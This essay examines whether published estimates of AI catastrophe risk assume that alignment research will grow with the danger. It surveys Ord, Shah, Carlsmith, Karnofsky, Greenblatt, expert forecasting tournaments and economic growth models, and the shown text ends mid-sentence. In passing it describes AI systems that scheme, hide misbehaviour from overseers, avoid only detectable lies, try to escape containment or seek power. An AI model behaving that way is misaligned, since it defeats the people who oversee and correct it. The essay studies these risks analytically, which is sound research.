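# Do AI Risk Forecasts Assume That Alignment Effort Will Grow with the Danger?

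## What a risk forecast must assume about future safety work

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers and users intend. It is the central part of AI safety, which also includes interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model) and testing models for dangerous behaviour. *Safety effort* is the people, money and computing power that go into AI safety. *Capability* is what a system can do, whatever its goals. Alignment researchers worry that a highly capable system with goals nobody intended might resist the people trying to correct it.

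Many researchers and forecasters have estimated the probability that AI development will end in catastrophe. This number is often called p(doom), a term that became common in 2023, after the release of the language model GPT-4. Published estimates differ widely, partly because forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve and how hard alignment is. Less visibly, they also mean different events by "catastrophe" and expect different amounts of safety work to happen before dangerous systems exist.

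### Which catastrophe

The most serious outcome that these forecasts consider is existential catastrophe, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated its probability by multiplying the probabilities of six claims, each conditional on the ones before: (1) by 2070, people can build AI systems that plan, understand their situation and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power; (2) people have strong incentives to build them; (3) aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; (4) some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage; (5) the power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power; and (6) this loss is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith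 put the overall probability at about 5 percent in 2021 and above 10 percent a year later. Future safety work affects at least two of the six claims, because what researchers learn affects how hard aligned systems are to build and whether people can stop a misaligned system that has started to seek power.

In a 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated the probability of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent from 1,321 answers to one wording of the question.

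Other forecasts set a lower threshold. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panellists estimated the chance that, within a five-year period, AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10 percent of the people alive. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, counted as catastrophic a million deaths, roughly one person in eight thousand, or $100 billion in losses. A forecast can also leave the event vague. *The Precipice* gives a figure for "unaligned artificial intelligence", and the essay *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* lists five kinds of disaster that the figure might cover, ranging from an AI system that seizes power to one that faithfully serves a malicious owner. Alignment research helps with the system that seizes power but does little about the malicious owner,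 so how much a growing safety effort could matter depends partly on which event is being forecast.

### Why the amount of safety work changes the answer

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) presents an economist's model of a leading AI company that divides its computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge that scales down the *hazard* of every later, stronger model. Hazard is the probability of catastrophe in one period, given that none has happened before. Twelve monthly hazards of 0.01 sum to 0.12, which gives a one-year risk of 1 − e^(−0.12), or roughly 11 percent.

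Gan applies this to a *takeoff*. The word generally means the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it; Gan's version starts with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that outclasses the top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. If the company goes at full speed, with 5 percent of its computing power in safety research, catastrophe has a probability of 75 percent. If it first puts everything into safety research and only afterwards follows the same development path, the figure is 8 percent. The machines at the end are equally capable in both cases. These are outputs of assumed inputs, and the 75 percent is itself a judgment that Gan took from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. But the size of the gap is typical of what people in the field believe. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment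 risk*, put the risk of AI takeover at 7 percent in a world with strong international cooperation and ten years of heavy safety investment, and at 75 percent in a world with almost no dedicated effort. (Political will and available time change along with effort in Greenblatt's plans, so effort alone does not account for the whole difference.)

An overall forecast therefore has a structure, whether or not the forecaster writes it down. Let *e* stand for a possible level of future safety effort. Then

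P(catastrophe) = Σ P(*e*) × P(catastrophe | *e*),

where the sum runs over all the levels the forecaster thinks possible. Somebody who accepted both of Greenblatt's extreme figures could still publish any number between 7 and 75 percent, just by changing the weights P(*e*).

### Two kinds of estimate

A *business-as-usual estimate* is a risk estimate that assumes concern and safety effort stay at today's level. It puts all the weight in the formula on one value of *e*. An *estimate with response* allows for the extra safety effort the forecaster expects. Ord's figure of about 1 in 10 for the coming century is an estimate with response.

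Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, makes the same distinction in everyday words, between a prediction, which is what the speaker would bet on, and a warning, which is what the speaker thinks will happen unless somebody acts. Business-as-usual estimates are warnings, and errors arise mainly when readers mistake them for predictions or when forecasters switch between the two without noticing.

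Saeri and colleagues come close to measuring the difference. They asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks in a Delphi study, an anonymous survey with several rounds in which participants read each other's reasons and can revise their answers. Under business as usual, with no new AI-specific precautions, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm within five years. With "pragmatic mitigations" in place, only five risks stayed above 10 percent. The second set of answers is not an estimate with response, because the experts assumed the mitigations were in place. A forecast would combine both sets with the probability that anybody adopts the mitigations.

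Most surveys let respondents decide how much future safety work to assume. The 2023 researcher question does not mention safety effort, so two researchers may both answer 5 percent even though one expects a large response and the other expects none. The Forecasting Research Institute specified the pace of AI progress to 2030 but not the response to it. Its median expert gave a 2 percent chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow, and 10 percent if it is rapid. In their written reasons, some panellists said that smaller disasters would bring protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity, while others did not count on it. The medians do not show this disagreement.

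Such figures should therefore be compared only after checking their conditions. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) does this properly. Its baseline is the 75 percent for a full-speed takeoff. That is compatible with the unconditional 25 percent that the forecasting group Samotsvety gave in 2022 for AI takeover by 2100 because, as the paper notes, a figure with that condition should be higher than an unconditional one.

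Some writers would rather not use a single probability of doom. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, asks instead for "action-conditional doom", the probability given a particular course of action. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, the post that collects these remarks, proposes at least separating the risk of building superintelligence soon, under present conditions and with present techniques, from the risk all things considered. A commenter on the post objected that developers will not be using present techniques by then, so the present-techniques figure could drastically overstate the danger, and people would quote it as a forecast anyway. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, complains that people at AI companies recite a probability of doom as if it were fate, when their own choices help to set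 it. Both complaints are fair, and both concern probabilities quoted without their conditions.

"Today's level" is ambiguous too, because it could mean a share of resources or an absolute amount. In Gan's full-speed case, the company's *safety share*, the fraction of its total resources that goes to safety, stays at 5 percent. But total computing power doubles every six months, so the computing power used for safety research grows eightfold over the 18-month takeoff. One forecaster could call this business as usual because the share is constant, while another could call it an enormous response. A strict business-as-usual estimate holds the amount of safety effort fixed.

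### The chain from danger to lower risk

If a risk estimate is lower than the business-as-usual estimate because it assumes that safety work will respond to growing danger, it relies on several steps, any of which can fail. People must notice that the danger is growing and supply money and staff, the work must produce knowledge, and developers must apply that knowledge in time to reduce the risk.

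Danger can grow without people seeing it. Carlsmith expects early warnings, such as weak systems that lie to their users or try to break out of a contained environment. But a more capable system is better at predicting which misbehaviour humans will catch. Warnings could therefore become rarer as capability rises even if nobody has solved the underlying problem, and people would see the decline as a sign of success.

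People can also see a danger clearly and do too little. Carlsmith uses climate change as a comparison. The first calculations of the greenhouse effect date from 1896, the subject reached the highest levels of government in the late 1960s, and scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, yet the problem kept growing. Carlsmith grants that AI harms could be more immediate and easier to trace to a cause, which would help. Schubert thinks that people generally underrate how hard others will work to avoid a disaster, but still lists conditions under which those efforts fall short. The catastrophe may arrive too fast, be hard to observe, or matter less to voters than more pressing concerns. Conflict and free-riding may get in the way, or the problem may prove technically harder than anyone expected. AI could plausibly meet all of these conditions.

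Money and staff then have to produce knowledge. This may be the least certain step because, as Gan points out, nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. Gan's scenario uses a fitted value, which implies that a company devoting all its computing power to safety research would halve the hazard every 2.9 months. Even at that pace, the company would need more than 17 months to bring the hazard from the scenario's most advanced model below a ceiling of roughly 1 percent a month. If safety research is half as productive as the fitted value implies, this would take twice as long.

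Safety knowledge reduces risk only if developers use it, and some may not wait for it. Carlsmith describes companies or states that press ahead because they think the risk is lower or accept more risk for profit or advantage, and whose progress puts pressure on more cautious rivals. The knowledge can also be the wrong kind. For example, developers who penalise a system for lying in training may teach it to avoid only the lies they can detect. The risk would then hardly fall, even though every earlier step had succeeded.

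A low forecast need not assume that alignment effort will grow with the danger. *Success without dignity* considers a future with "essentially no growth from here in the size or influence" of the research fields concerned with existential risk from misaligned AI, and still finds a nontrivial chance of avoiding an AI takeover. A forecaster who thinks alignment is fairly easy can estimate a low risk under business as usual. One has to ask the forecaster whether a low figure assumes growing effort.

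### An invented example

The following numbers are invented to show how much the assumption can matter. Suppose that the yearly hazard equals danger divided by safety effort. The hazard starts at 1 percent, and danger doubles every year, from 1 in the first year to 16 in the fifth. Three forecasters disagree only about safety effort. One expects it to stay fixed, another expects it to grow 21 percent a year (a rate taken from data on the real field), and the third expects it to double every year.

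| Year | Danger | Hazard if effort stays fixed | Hazard if effort grows 21% a year | Hazard if effort doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 2 | 2% | 1.7% | 1% |
| 3 | 4 | 4% | 2.7% | 1% |
| 4 | 8 | 8% | 4.5% | 1% |
| 5 | 16 | 16% | 7.5% | 1% |
| **Risk over five years** | | **28%** | **16%** | **5%** |

The bottom row comes from multiplying together each year's chance of survival. With fixed effort, the product is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.92 × 0.84, or about 0.72, which leaves a 28 percent risk.

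If safety effort grows 21 percent a year while danger doubles, the hazard still rises by about 65 percent a year. The hazard stays level only if effort grows as fast as danger. With fixed effort, nearly half of the five-year risk falls in the last year, so the forecast depends most on the safety effort of year five, which a forecaster in year one knows least about.

The example also assumes that the chain works perfectly, so that doubling effort immediately halves the hazard. On that assumption, the forecaster who expects effort to double every year gets a five-year risk of 5 percent. If returns diminish, so that hazard falls only with the square root of effort, the risk is 11 percent. If returns stay proportional but research takes two years to reach deployed systems, the risk is 14 percent, and the delay removes about two-fifths of the benefit of the doubling.

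A fourth forecaster gives even odds to fixed effort and to yearly doubling. Averaging the 28 and 5 percent estimates for those cases gives about 16 percent, the same as for steady growth of 21 percent. This forecaster would lower the estimate towards 5 percent after news of a large and lasting rise in safety funding, and raise it towards 28 percent after news of stagnation.

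## Forecasts that count on a growing response

Unlike the forecasters in the invented example, real forecasters seldom give a growth rate for safety effort. They usually express their expectation in a sentence beside the estimate or in the wording of a condition, and the reader has to work out how much of the estimate depends on it.

### Ord's two bullets

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI and 1 in 6 from all causes together. He wrote that his estimates would have been "substantially higher" if he had assumed business as usual, but that they would then have overstated the danger, because people will probably make substantial efforts to reduce the risks as they grow.

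Ord also compared humanity's situation to Russian roulette, and the comparison shows how large a response he assumed. Humanity was heading towards playing with two bullets in the gun, but he thinks it will remove one before pulling the trigger and might just have time to remove the other. With a six-chambered revolver, removing one of the two bullets lowers the chance of death from one in three to one in six, which is Ord's overall estimate, so the response he expects halves the total risk.

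Ord does not divide the removed bullet among the separate risks, so we can infer much less from the image about AI alone. If the risks are independent, the business-as-usual risk from AI would be about 28 percent if the whole response went into AI, and 10 percent, the figure he published, if none of it did. If the response halved every risk, the figure would be roughly 20 percent, which is the natural guess.

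In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord looks at how the risks from climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI have changed since he wrote *The Precipice*. He gives two reasons a risk estimate can fall. People may have acted to reduce the danger, as they did when they brought carbon emissions below the business-as-usual path. Or they may have learned that the danger was smaller than they thought, as climate scientists did when they narrowed their estimates of how strongly the planet warms. Either more alignment research or news that alignment is easier than researchers feared would lower an AI risk forecast, so a falling forecast is not by itself evidence that people have responded to the danger.

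In the talk's nuclear example, effort fell as the danger rose. Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised the risk of nuclear war, and the last arms control treaty between Russia and the United States was about to expire. Meanwhile, the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45 percent of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, stopped funding that work, and experts had to leave the field when the world needed them more than at any time in three decades.

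Covid is harder to interpret. Ord had expected a clear and present danger to unite people, and it did for a few months, until they split along the usual national and political lines. Several companies and laboratories had vaccines ready within a year, when the previous record was ten years. But biosecurity specialists had expected a burst of spending on defences against the *next* pandemic, followed by neglect, and the burst never came. Spending was disappointing in Britain and worse in the United States. So people responded much more strongly to the emergency they were in than to one they could foresee. Forecasts that count on a response to AI mostly depend on people acting in advance, since much alignment research has to happen before the dangerous system exists.

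Ord saw both good and bad developments in AI itself. He welcomed the improvements in governance: American export controls on advanced chips in October 2022, public warnings by leading AI scientists in May 2023, and then a declaration on AI risk by 28 countries and the European Union and new government safety institutes in the United States and Britain. But he was concerned about racing. AI laboratories that had once been fairly academic and cautious now depended on large technology companies for computing power, and he worried that those companies would push them into riskier releases and make it harder to stop in an emergency. He did not discuss how many people work on alignment or how much money they have, which would be the most useful information here.

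He gave no new probability either. He explained that he rounds his figures, usually to the nearest factor of 10, and that none of the risks had changed that much. But the response assumed in *The Precipice* changes the estimate by only a factor of two, so the published 1 in 10 might stay the same even if that response failed completely.

### Shah and the people who respond by default

People often cite Rohin Shah as an optimist about AI risk because of AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an interview from August 2019, when he was a doctoral student in AI safety at Berkeley. The interviewers asked how likely things are to go well by default, without additional safety research by people like themselves. Shah said 80 to 90 percent and settled, with some discomfort, on 90. AI Impacts' summary words the condition as no additional intervention from current *longtermists*, people who consider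 protecting the far future a leading moral priority, many of whom work on AI safety for that reason.

Shah's estimate relies mainly on a response to the danger, though it could easily be mistaken for a business-as-usual estimate. He is optimistic mainly because he expects AI to improve gradually, so that systems fail in small ways before they can fail in ways that kill everyone, and he expects ordinary AI researchers to then correct the underlying fault. He also thinks developers have every reason to be careful, because extinction would be as bad for them as for anyone else. The estimate's condition excludes only the extra efforts of one group of people, so everyone else can still react.

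The interviewers asked Shah whether researchers would really correct the fault or just patch the symptom and release the system again. He cited fairness, where a great deal of research followed the discovery that AI systems treat groups of people unfairly. Companies kept deploying the systems meanwhile, which Shah thinks was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. This precedent is only partly reassuring for alignment, because unfair decisions have victims and show up in statistics, while a system that hides its goals may give people nothing to complain about. Shah said he would be very surprised if a deception that ended in extinction had no weaker forerunner that somebody caught, though he admitted he had no particular argument that this couldn't happen. He added that historical case studies of how the AI community deals with problems as they arise could change his mind.

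His answer for a sudden takeoff shows roughly how much he expects this ordinary correction to reduce the risk. If AI went from below human level to far above it within a week, he would put the chance of doom at 70 percent or more. The comparison is imperfect, since he said he hardly understood what such a world would be like and trusted this number less than most of his others. Still, his estimate of the risk is about seven times as high when researchers can't react.

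Readers commenting on Asya Bergal's summary of the interview, *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* (2019), asked what the 90 percent covers. Shah replied that he had considered only AI systems that work against humans in pursuit of goals that are not ours. The figure leaves out other ways the future could go badly, such as AI corrupting people's values. He also told readers not to take the number too seriously, since at another time of day he might have said 80 or 95 percent, though probably not 70 or 99.

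In a separate exchange of online comments, Shah included the missing group, longtermists. He put the risk at 1 in 10 if they do nothing, supposed that their work could halve it, and arrived at an unconditional estimate of 1 in 20. When someone asked what a surprisingly large effort would achieve, he thought it might lower the risk to 1 in 25 or 1 in 30, or even to 1 in 1,000 if the work were very successful. That last condition concerns results more than hours worked. He called the 1 in 20 "very made up", even more so than the 1 in 10.

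Shah estimates that the effort he expects from longtermists will halve the risk, but that a lot more effort on top of that would remove only a fifth to a third of what is left. His questioner offered two explanations for the difference. Returns to safety work might fall steeply from the present level, or effort might grow so much anyway that the easy gains would be used up before any unexpected effort was added. Shah leaned towards the second explanation. The forecast therefore counts on a large increase in effort, but readers learn this only from his reply to a follow-up question about diminishing returns.

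Later in the exchange, Shah raised his estimates of the risk to roughly 15 percent without longtermists and 9 percent with them. He had been thinking about sudden takeoffs, and his pessimism about them added about 5 percentage points to the first estimate and about 4 to the second. Longtermists now remove two-fifths of the risk instead of half, and only one of the 5 points that come from sudden takeoffs. Though he did not point this out, his figures imply that he expects safety effort to do much less good when there is little time to react.

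His questioner raised a more basic objection: a country or company bears only a small part of the harm from an existential catastrophe. Most of it falls on other countries and on future generations, so even well-informed decision-makers will do far less than they should. Shah agreed and said this is why he works on alignment, but he doesn't think it makes the risk high in absolute terms. He thinks a society that cared impartially about everyone would get the risk well below 1 percent, so an estimate of 10 percent already reflects serious underinvestment. He expects many groups, including longtermists, to argue over any decision as important as building powerful AI, with somebody raising most of the relevant considerations and the result being fairly cautious.

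Shah also compared his forecast with Ord's and found that they disagree less than their reputations suggest. Ord's estimate rises from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5 if one assumes that somebody develops artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially all human cognitive work, this century. That is four times Shah's original 1 in 20, a difference Shah thought small given how uncertain both of them are. According to Shah, Ord prefers unconditional estimates because it is usually unclear what one is conditioning on, but liked "without action from longtermists" as a precise condition. The phrase specifies whose effort a forecaster should leave out but not how much everybody else will do, and Shah's own forecast relies mostly on everybody else's effort.

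### Correction as part of a product

Carlsmith's estimate of about 5 percent does not include a separate probability for future safety effort. In 2021, Carlsmith assigned the six claims probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 percent. The first four multiply to about 14 percent, the chance that by 2070 misaligned systems have sought power and done more than a trillion dollars of damage. The fifth, 40 percent, is the chance that this power-seeking then grows until humanity has permanently lost control. Carlsmith therefore thought people would probably recover from such a disaster.

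The report has a separate chapter on correction. Early failures give people evidence of the problem and a reason to fix it, and a misaligned system that tries to gain power has to contend with humans and other AI systems. Carlsmith weighs these points against the fading warnings and incautious competitors already described. He includes all of these considerations in the 40 percent estimate without giving any of them a separate number.

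If power-seeking that had passed the trillion-dollar mark always ended in takeover, the overall risk would be about 13 percent, so correction at that stage reduces the forecast by a factor of 2.5 at most. The reduction is probably smaller, because some of those systems would fail to take over even if nobody tried to stop them. We can't set a similar limit for the effect of research done beforehand. That research affects the claim that aligned systems are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones, and Carlsmith's 40 percent for that claim combines how hard the problem is with how much work people will have done on it by then. Two forecasters could agree on the 40 percent even if one expects an easy problem and little work while the other expects a hard problem and a lot of work.

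Holden Karnofsky, who has directed much philanthropic funding for AI safety, does separate out part of this in *Success without dignity* (2023). His no-growth condition also rules out surprising insights from the fields concerned with misaligned AI. His hope rests partly on the luck that fairly simple measures in training and testing may be enough to keep AI systems of roughly human ability under control. Developers could then set many copies of those systems to work on safety. He meant this as an argument for working harder, since the outcome is still open, and he did not give a precise probability.

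The condition is clearer than most, but it holds fixed only the specialist fields. Developers in Karnofsky's story still deal with misbehaviour that makes a product less useful. If they run a million copies of an AI system on alignment problems, the computing power used for safety grows enormously even if the field hires nobody. The essay therefore does not assume that total safety effort stays fixed.

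### What forecasters wrote in two studies

Ord, Shah, Carlsmith and Karnofsky all work professionally on existential risk. One might expect outsiders with much lower risk estimates to rely more on a growing response, and two studies collected their reasons for those estimates.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, mostly on short-range questions about politics and economics. They forecast several global risks, discussed them in teams, and wrote down the main arguments. On AI the two groups ended far apart. Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the median forecast for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38 percent among superforecasters and 3 percent among AI experts. For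 a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the medians were 2.13 and 12 percent. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

In their written reasons for low estimates, some teams argued that the field of AI safety is growing and will keep growing, and that AI systems may help with the work. Other teams replied that safety is not progressing as fast as AI itself, and that investment may stay too low because everyone would rather someone else paid and because the risks sound strange. Hadshar places this dispute well down the list of arguments. The core arguments were about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time to matter and whether it would have any plausible means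 of killing everyone.

Hadshar's summary lists 13 arguments for low risk, two of which concern safety effort. Three more involve people protecting themselves in other ways, by fighting back, refusing to give AI control of critical systems, or regulating it. The other eight are mostly about the limits of AI and the practical difficulty of extinction, for instance that millions of people live in very remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down. Counting arguments is a crude measure, since a forecaster may list ten and be moved by only one. But nothing in the summary suggests that the superforecasters' low estimates depend mainly on a surge of alignment research.

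In a survey after the tournament, participants gave new estimates on the assumption that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median risk of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and among the experts from 2 to 6 percent. Doubt about timing thus lowered the superforecasters' median estimate by a factor of more than four. Participants gave no comparable estimates on the assumption that safety effort would stop growing, so nobody knows how that would have changed their forecasts.

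The superforecasters did not think the existing effort was adequate either, even though they put the risk from AI at well under 1 percent. When asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters put another risk, nuclear weapons, first only in the survey after the tournament, when they imagined having $50 billion to distribute in a world that spends nothing on any of these risks.

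In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with a smaller group of 11 "skeptical" participants, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" experts. They had eight weeks to read, argue and look for questions whose answers would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the median skeptic's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25 to 20 percent. The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, which is narrower than Ord's definition.

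Rosenberg and colleagues attribute the gap to four disagreements: how soon AI will far surpass humans in every relevant field, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how adequately society will respond to the danger. They do not measure how much each contributes, but timing probably matters a great deal. The skeptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045.

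The skeptics may nevertheless be relying on a response more than their stated reasons suggest. They tended to start from the view that the world changes slowly, and slow change gives people time to notice problems and fix them. Somebody who expects humans to stay in control for four more centuries can expect plenty of alignment research without mentioning its funding. But the skeptics' longer-term answers suggest that they don't trust society to deal with every danger. The median skeptic gave a 30 percent chance that within the next thousand years AI will cause extinction, halve the population or leave people with very low well-being, against 40 percent in the concerned group.

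The concerned group assumed nearly the opposite. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study pointed out that these participants began explaining their position by claiming that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. The skeptics left this out when they restated the concerned view. The questions most likely to change the concerned group's minds were about alignment and alignment research. Skeptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. News about safety effort would therefore change the high forecasts more than the low ones.

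There is some direct evidence that it does. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk began to receive from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. These three had presumably expected some response from society, and the actual response was better than they expected. Three people are a tiny sample, and public attention does not mean that the necessary research will be completed. But they are the only participants in either study who are reported in the published summaries to have changed an estimate because of the response.

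### A price for five percent

The most explicit estimate of how alignment effort affects risk comes from an online comment. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is about AI systems far more capable than any human. *The title is reasonable* (Raemon, 2025) defended the claim in the book's title, which concerns systems built with anything like current techniques and understanding. Greenblatt, who soon afterwards published the four plans for misalignment risk, objected in the comments that developers will have a huge amount of AI labour available before they build systems that capable. Another commenter doubted that so much alignment work could be done without slowing AI development. Greenblatt admitted that he had not properly analysed the question, and tried to do so on the spot.

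Greenblatt imagined a company that spends 5 percent of its resources throughout on reducing the risk of AI takeover and never slows down for long. The 5 percent excludes safety work that pays for itself, such as stopping a model from cheating on its training tasks. The important moment comes when an AI is capable enough for people to hand all safety work over to it. Greenblatt thought that, by default, such an AI has about a 40 percent chance of *scheming*, or secretly working towards its own goals while pretending to share those of its developers. If the company directs its safety resources well, the risk falls to about 15 percent. If it directs them as he expects today's companies to, the risk falls only to 25 percent.

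An AI that doesn't scheme can still be unfit to take over safety research, for instance because it has poor judgement on questions whose answers nobody can check. Greenblatt put this second risk at 20 percent with well-directed effort and 60 percent with the effort he expects. Combining this with the risk of scheming, he arrived at overall risks of about 25 and 70 percent, though his components for well-directed effort combine to a little over 30 percent. He soon decided the 60 percent was too pessimistic, as did Shah, who thinks AI systems good enough to automate capability research will mostly be good enough for alignment research too.

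The company spends the same 5 percent in both cases. The whole difference between 25 and 70 percent comes from what it spends the money on and whether it seriously tries to use the results. In the formula that weights each level of effort by its probability, *e* must therefore include the quality of the effort as well as the amount. A forecaster who correctly predicts a tenfold rise in safety spending could still be badly wrong about the risk if they wrongly assume that people will spend the money well.

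Greenblatt offered all this as a quick guess. He followed the factor of three with "Idk?" and said he expected to become more worried after thinking the question through. But he stated a level of effort and the risk with and without it, so readers who disagree can say where. He left one assumption about growth unquantified. While estimating how much research would get done in time, he added in brackets, "Presumably the AI safety field is growing over this period?"

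### Stated and unstated assumptions

The forecasts differ in whether they mention future safety effort at all, and also in whether they put a number on what it achieves.

| Forecast | Risk from AI | Future safety effort | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 10% over a century | Stated: grows substantially as risks escalate | Halves the risk from all causes; no figure for AI |
| Shah, without longtermists | 10%, later about 15% | Partly stated: ordinary researchers correct faults | No figure |
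| Shah, with longtermists | 5%, later about 9% | Stated: longtermists add to the default response | Cuts the risk by half, later by two-fifths |
| Karnofsky | No point estimate | Stated: specialist fields do not grow | No figure |
| Greenblatt | About 25% or 70% | Stated: a constant 5% of a company's resources | Cuts the risk of scheming threefold if well directed |
| Carlsmith | 5%, later above 10% | Discussed at length | Merged into the probabilities of several claims |
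| Persuasion tournament | 0.38% and 3% (extinction) | Left to each forecaster | Unknown |
| Study of 22 participants | 0.12% and 20% | Left to each forecaster | Unknown |

Forecasters who quantify the effect of a growing response estimate a modest one. Ord's estimate is a factor of two, Shah's is two or a little less, and Greenblatt's is three for one component under good management. The skeptics and the concerned group in the 22-person study differ by a factor of more than 160. If the forecasters who left their assumption unstated had a similar effect in mind, changing the assumption would move their estimates noticeably but leave the two groups far apart. Most of the disagreement must then have other causes, and the obvious candidates are timing and the difficulty of killing everyone.

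Shah's and Ord's factors of two measure different things, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the comparison. Shah's factor covers only the contribution of longtermists. His 10 percent already includes the correction he expects from ordinary researchers, which, judging by his answer about a sudden takeoff, could lower the risk by a factor of seven. Ord's factor compares his forecast with business as usual. Shah's "1 in 10 without longtermists" therefore assumes a world full of people reacting to AI, while the higher risk that Ord's image implies assumes that nobody does more than today.

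## Economic models in which safety spending rises with wealth and risk

Ord and Shah expect people to work harder on safety as AI becomes more dangerous, but neither derives the size of the response. Some economists have done so for existential risks in general, using standard assumptions about what people want. As people grow richer, each extra purchase benefits them less, while they would still lose everything if they died. They should therefore spend a growing share of their income on staying alive, even if they care nothing about future generations.

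### What a year of life is worth

Economists often write a person's well-being in a given year as

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ),

where *c* is consumption, *ū* is a constant that sets how much better it is to be alive than dead, and γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ equals 1, the formula becomes a logarithm, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and no amount of consumption can lift well-being above *ū*. Most estimates, which come from how people invest, save and work, put γ above 1.

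With this formula, a year of life is worth ū·c^(γ−1) + 1/(1−γ) years of consumption. If γ is 1.5 and a year of life is worth four years of consumption today, it will be worth about 6.5 once people are twice as rich and 10 once they are four times as rich. So a richer person will pay a larger share of income for the same small reduction in risk.

The economist Charles Jones built this reasoning into a growth model in 2016. Scientists in the model can look for ideas that raise consumption or for ideas that save lives. If γ is high enough, the best plan shifts more and more scientists to saving lives, and consumption grows more slowly than it could. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) calls this a "pivot to safety" and lists signs that rich countries have been making it for decades. In Jones's data, health takes a rising share of both total spending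 and research. The cost of complying with health, safety and environmental rules has also climbed since 1970.

This evidence is correlational, and most of it comes from health spending, which is the most favourable case. A patient who pays for a treatment gets most of the benefit, whereas a company that pays for alignment research mainly protects other people. Health spending is therefore much better evidence of how people spend on their own safety than of how they spend on everybody's.

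### When risk rises and then falls

In Jones's model, growth creates no danger of its own. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, adapted it to catastrophes that people bring on themselves, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI that runs amok. (Other papers usually cite a later version, Aschenbrenner (2020).) The hazard in this model is

δ = δ̄ · C^ε · H^(−β).

- δ (delta) is the hazard, and δ̄ is a constant that sets its general level.
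- *C* is the world's total consumption, which stands in for all the activity that creates danger.
- *H* is the total quantity of safety goods, which covers anything that lowers the risk, from arms control treaties to secure laboratories.
- ε (epsilon) is the percentage by which the hazard rises when consumption rises by 1 percent.
- β (beta) is the percentage by which the hazard falls when safety goods rise by 1 percent.

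Suppose first that a fixed share of workers and scientists always works on safety. Consumption and safety goods then grow at the same rate in the long run, and the hazard grows at ε − β times that rate. If β is larger than ε, growth makes the world safer even though the share working on safety stays fixed. If ε is larger, the hazard grows without limit. Aschenbrenner thinks ε is probably larger, because technological dangers have multiplied over the past century even though the share of output that goes to safety seems to have risen. He looked for good data on that share and found none.

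He then hands the decision to a *social planner*, an imaginary figure who controls the whole economy and chooses whatever gives a typical person the best expected life. The planner divides workers according to the rule

safety workers / other workers = βδv / (1 − εδv),

where *v* is what survival is worth to a typical person, in years of consumption. Wealth enters this rule through *v* and danger enters through δ. Aschenbrenner illustrates the model with ε = 0.4, β = 0.3 and about 5 percent of workers in safety today. If the hazard doubled and *v* stayed the same, the rule would put about 10 percent of workers in safety. Another doubling would bring the share to about 21 percent. Here, then, is a precise version of the claim that effort grows with the danger.

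But the risk still rises if safety effort grows only in proportion to the danger. With β = 0.3, doubling the quantity of safety goods lowers the hazard by only 19 percent, so offsetting a doubling of the danger takes about ten times as many safety goods. The hazard therefore keeps rising for a long time even though the planner is responding in full. It starts to fall only after enough people have moved into safety work that safety goods grow much faster than consumption. This upside-down U is called an *existential risk Kuznets curve*, after a similar curve that economists use for pollution.

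The curve does not always turn down. The outcome depends on γ and on how far ε exceeds β:

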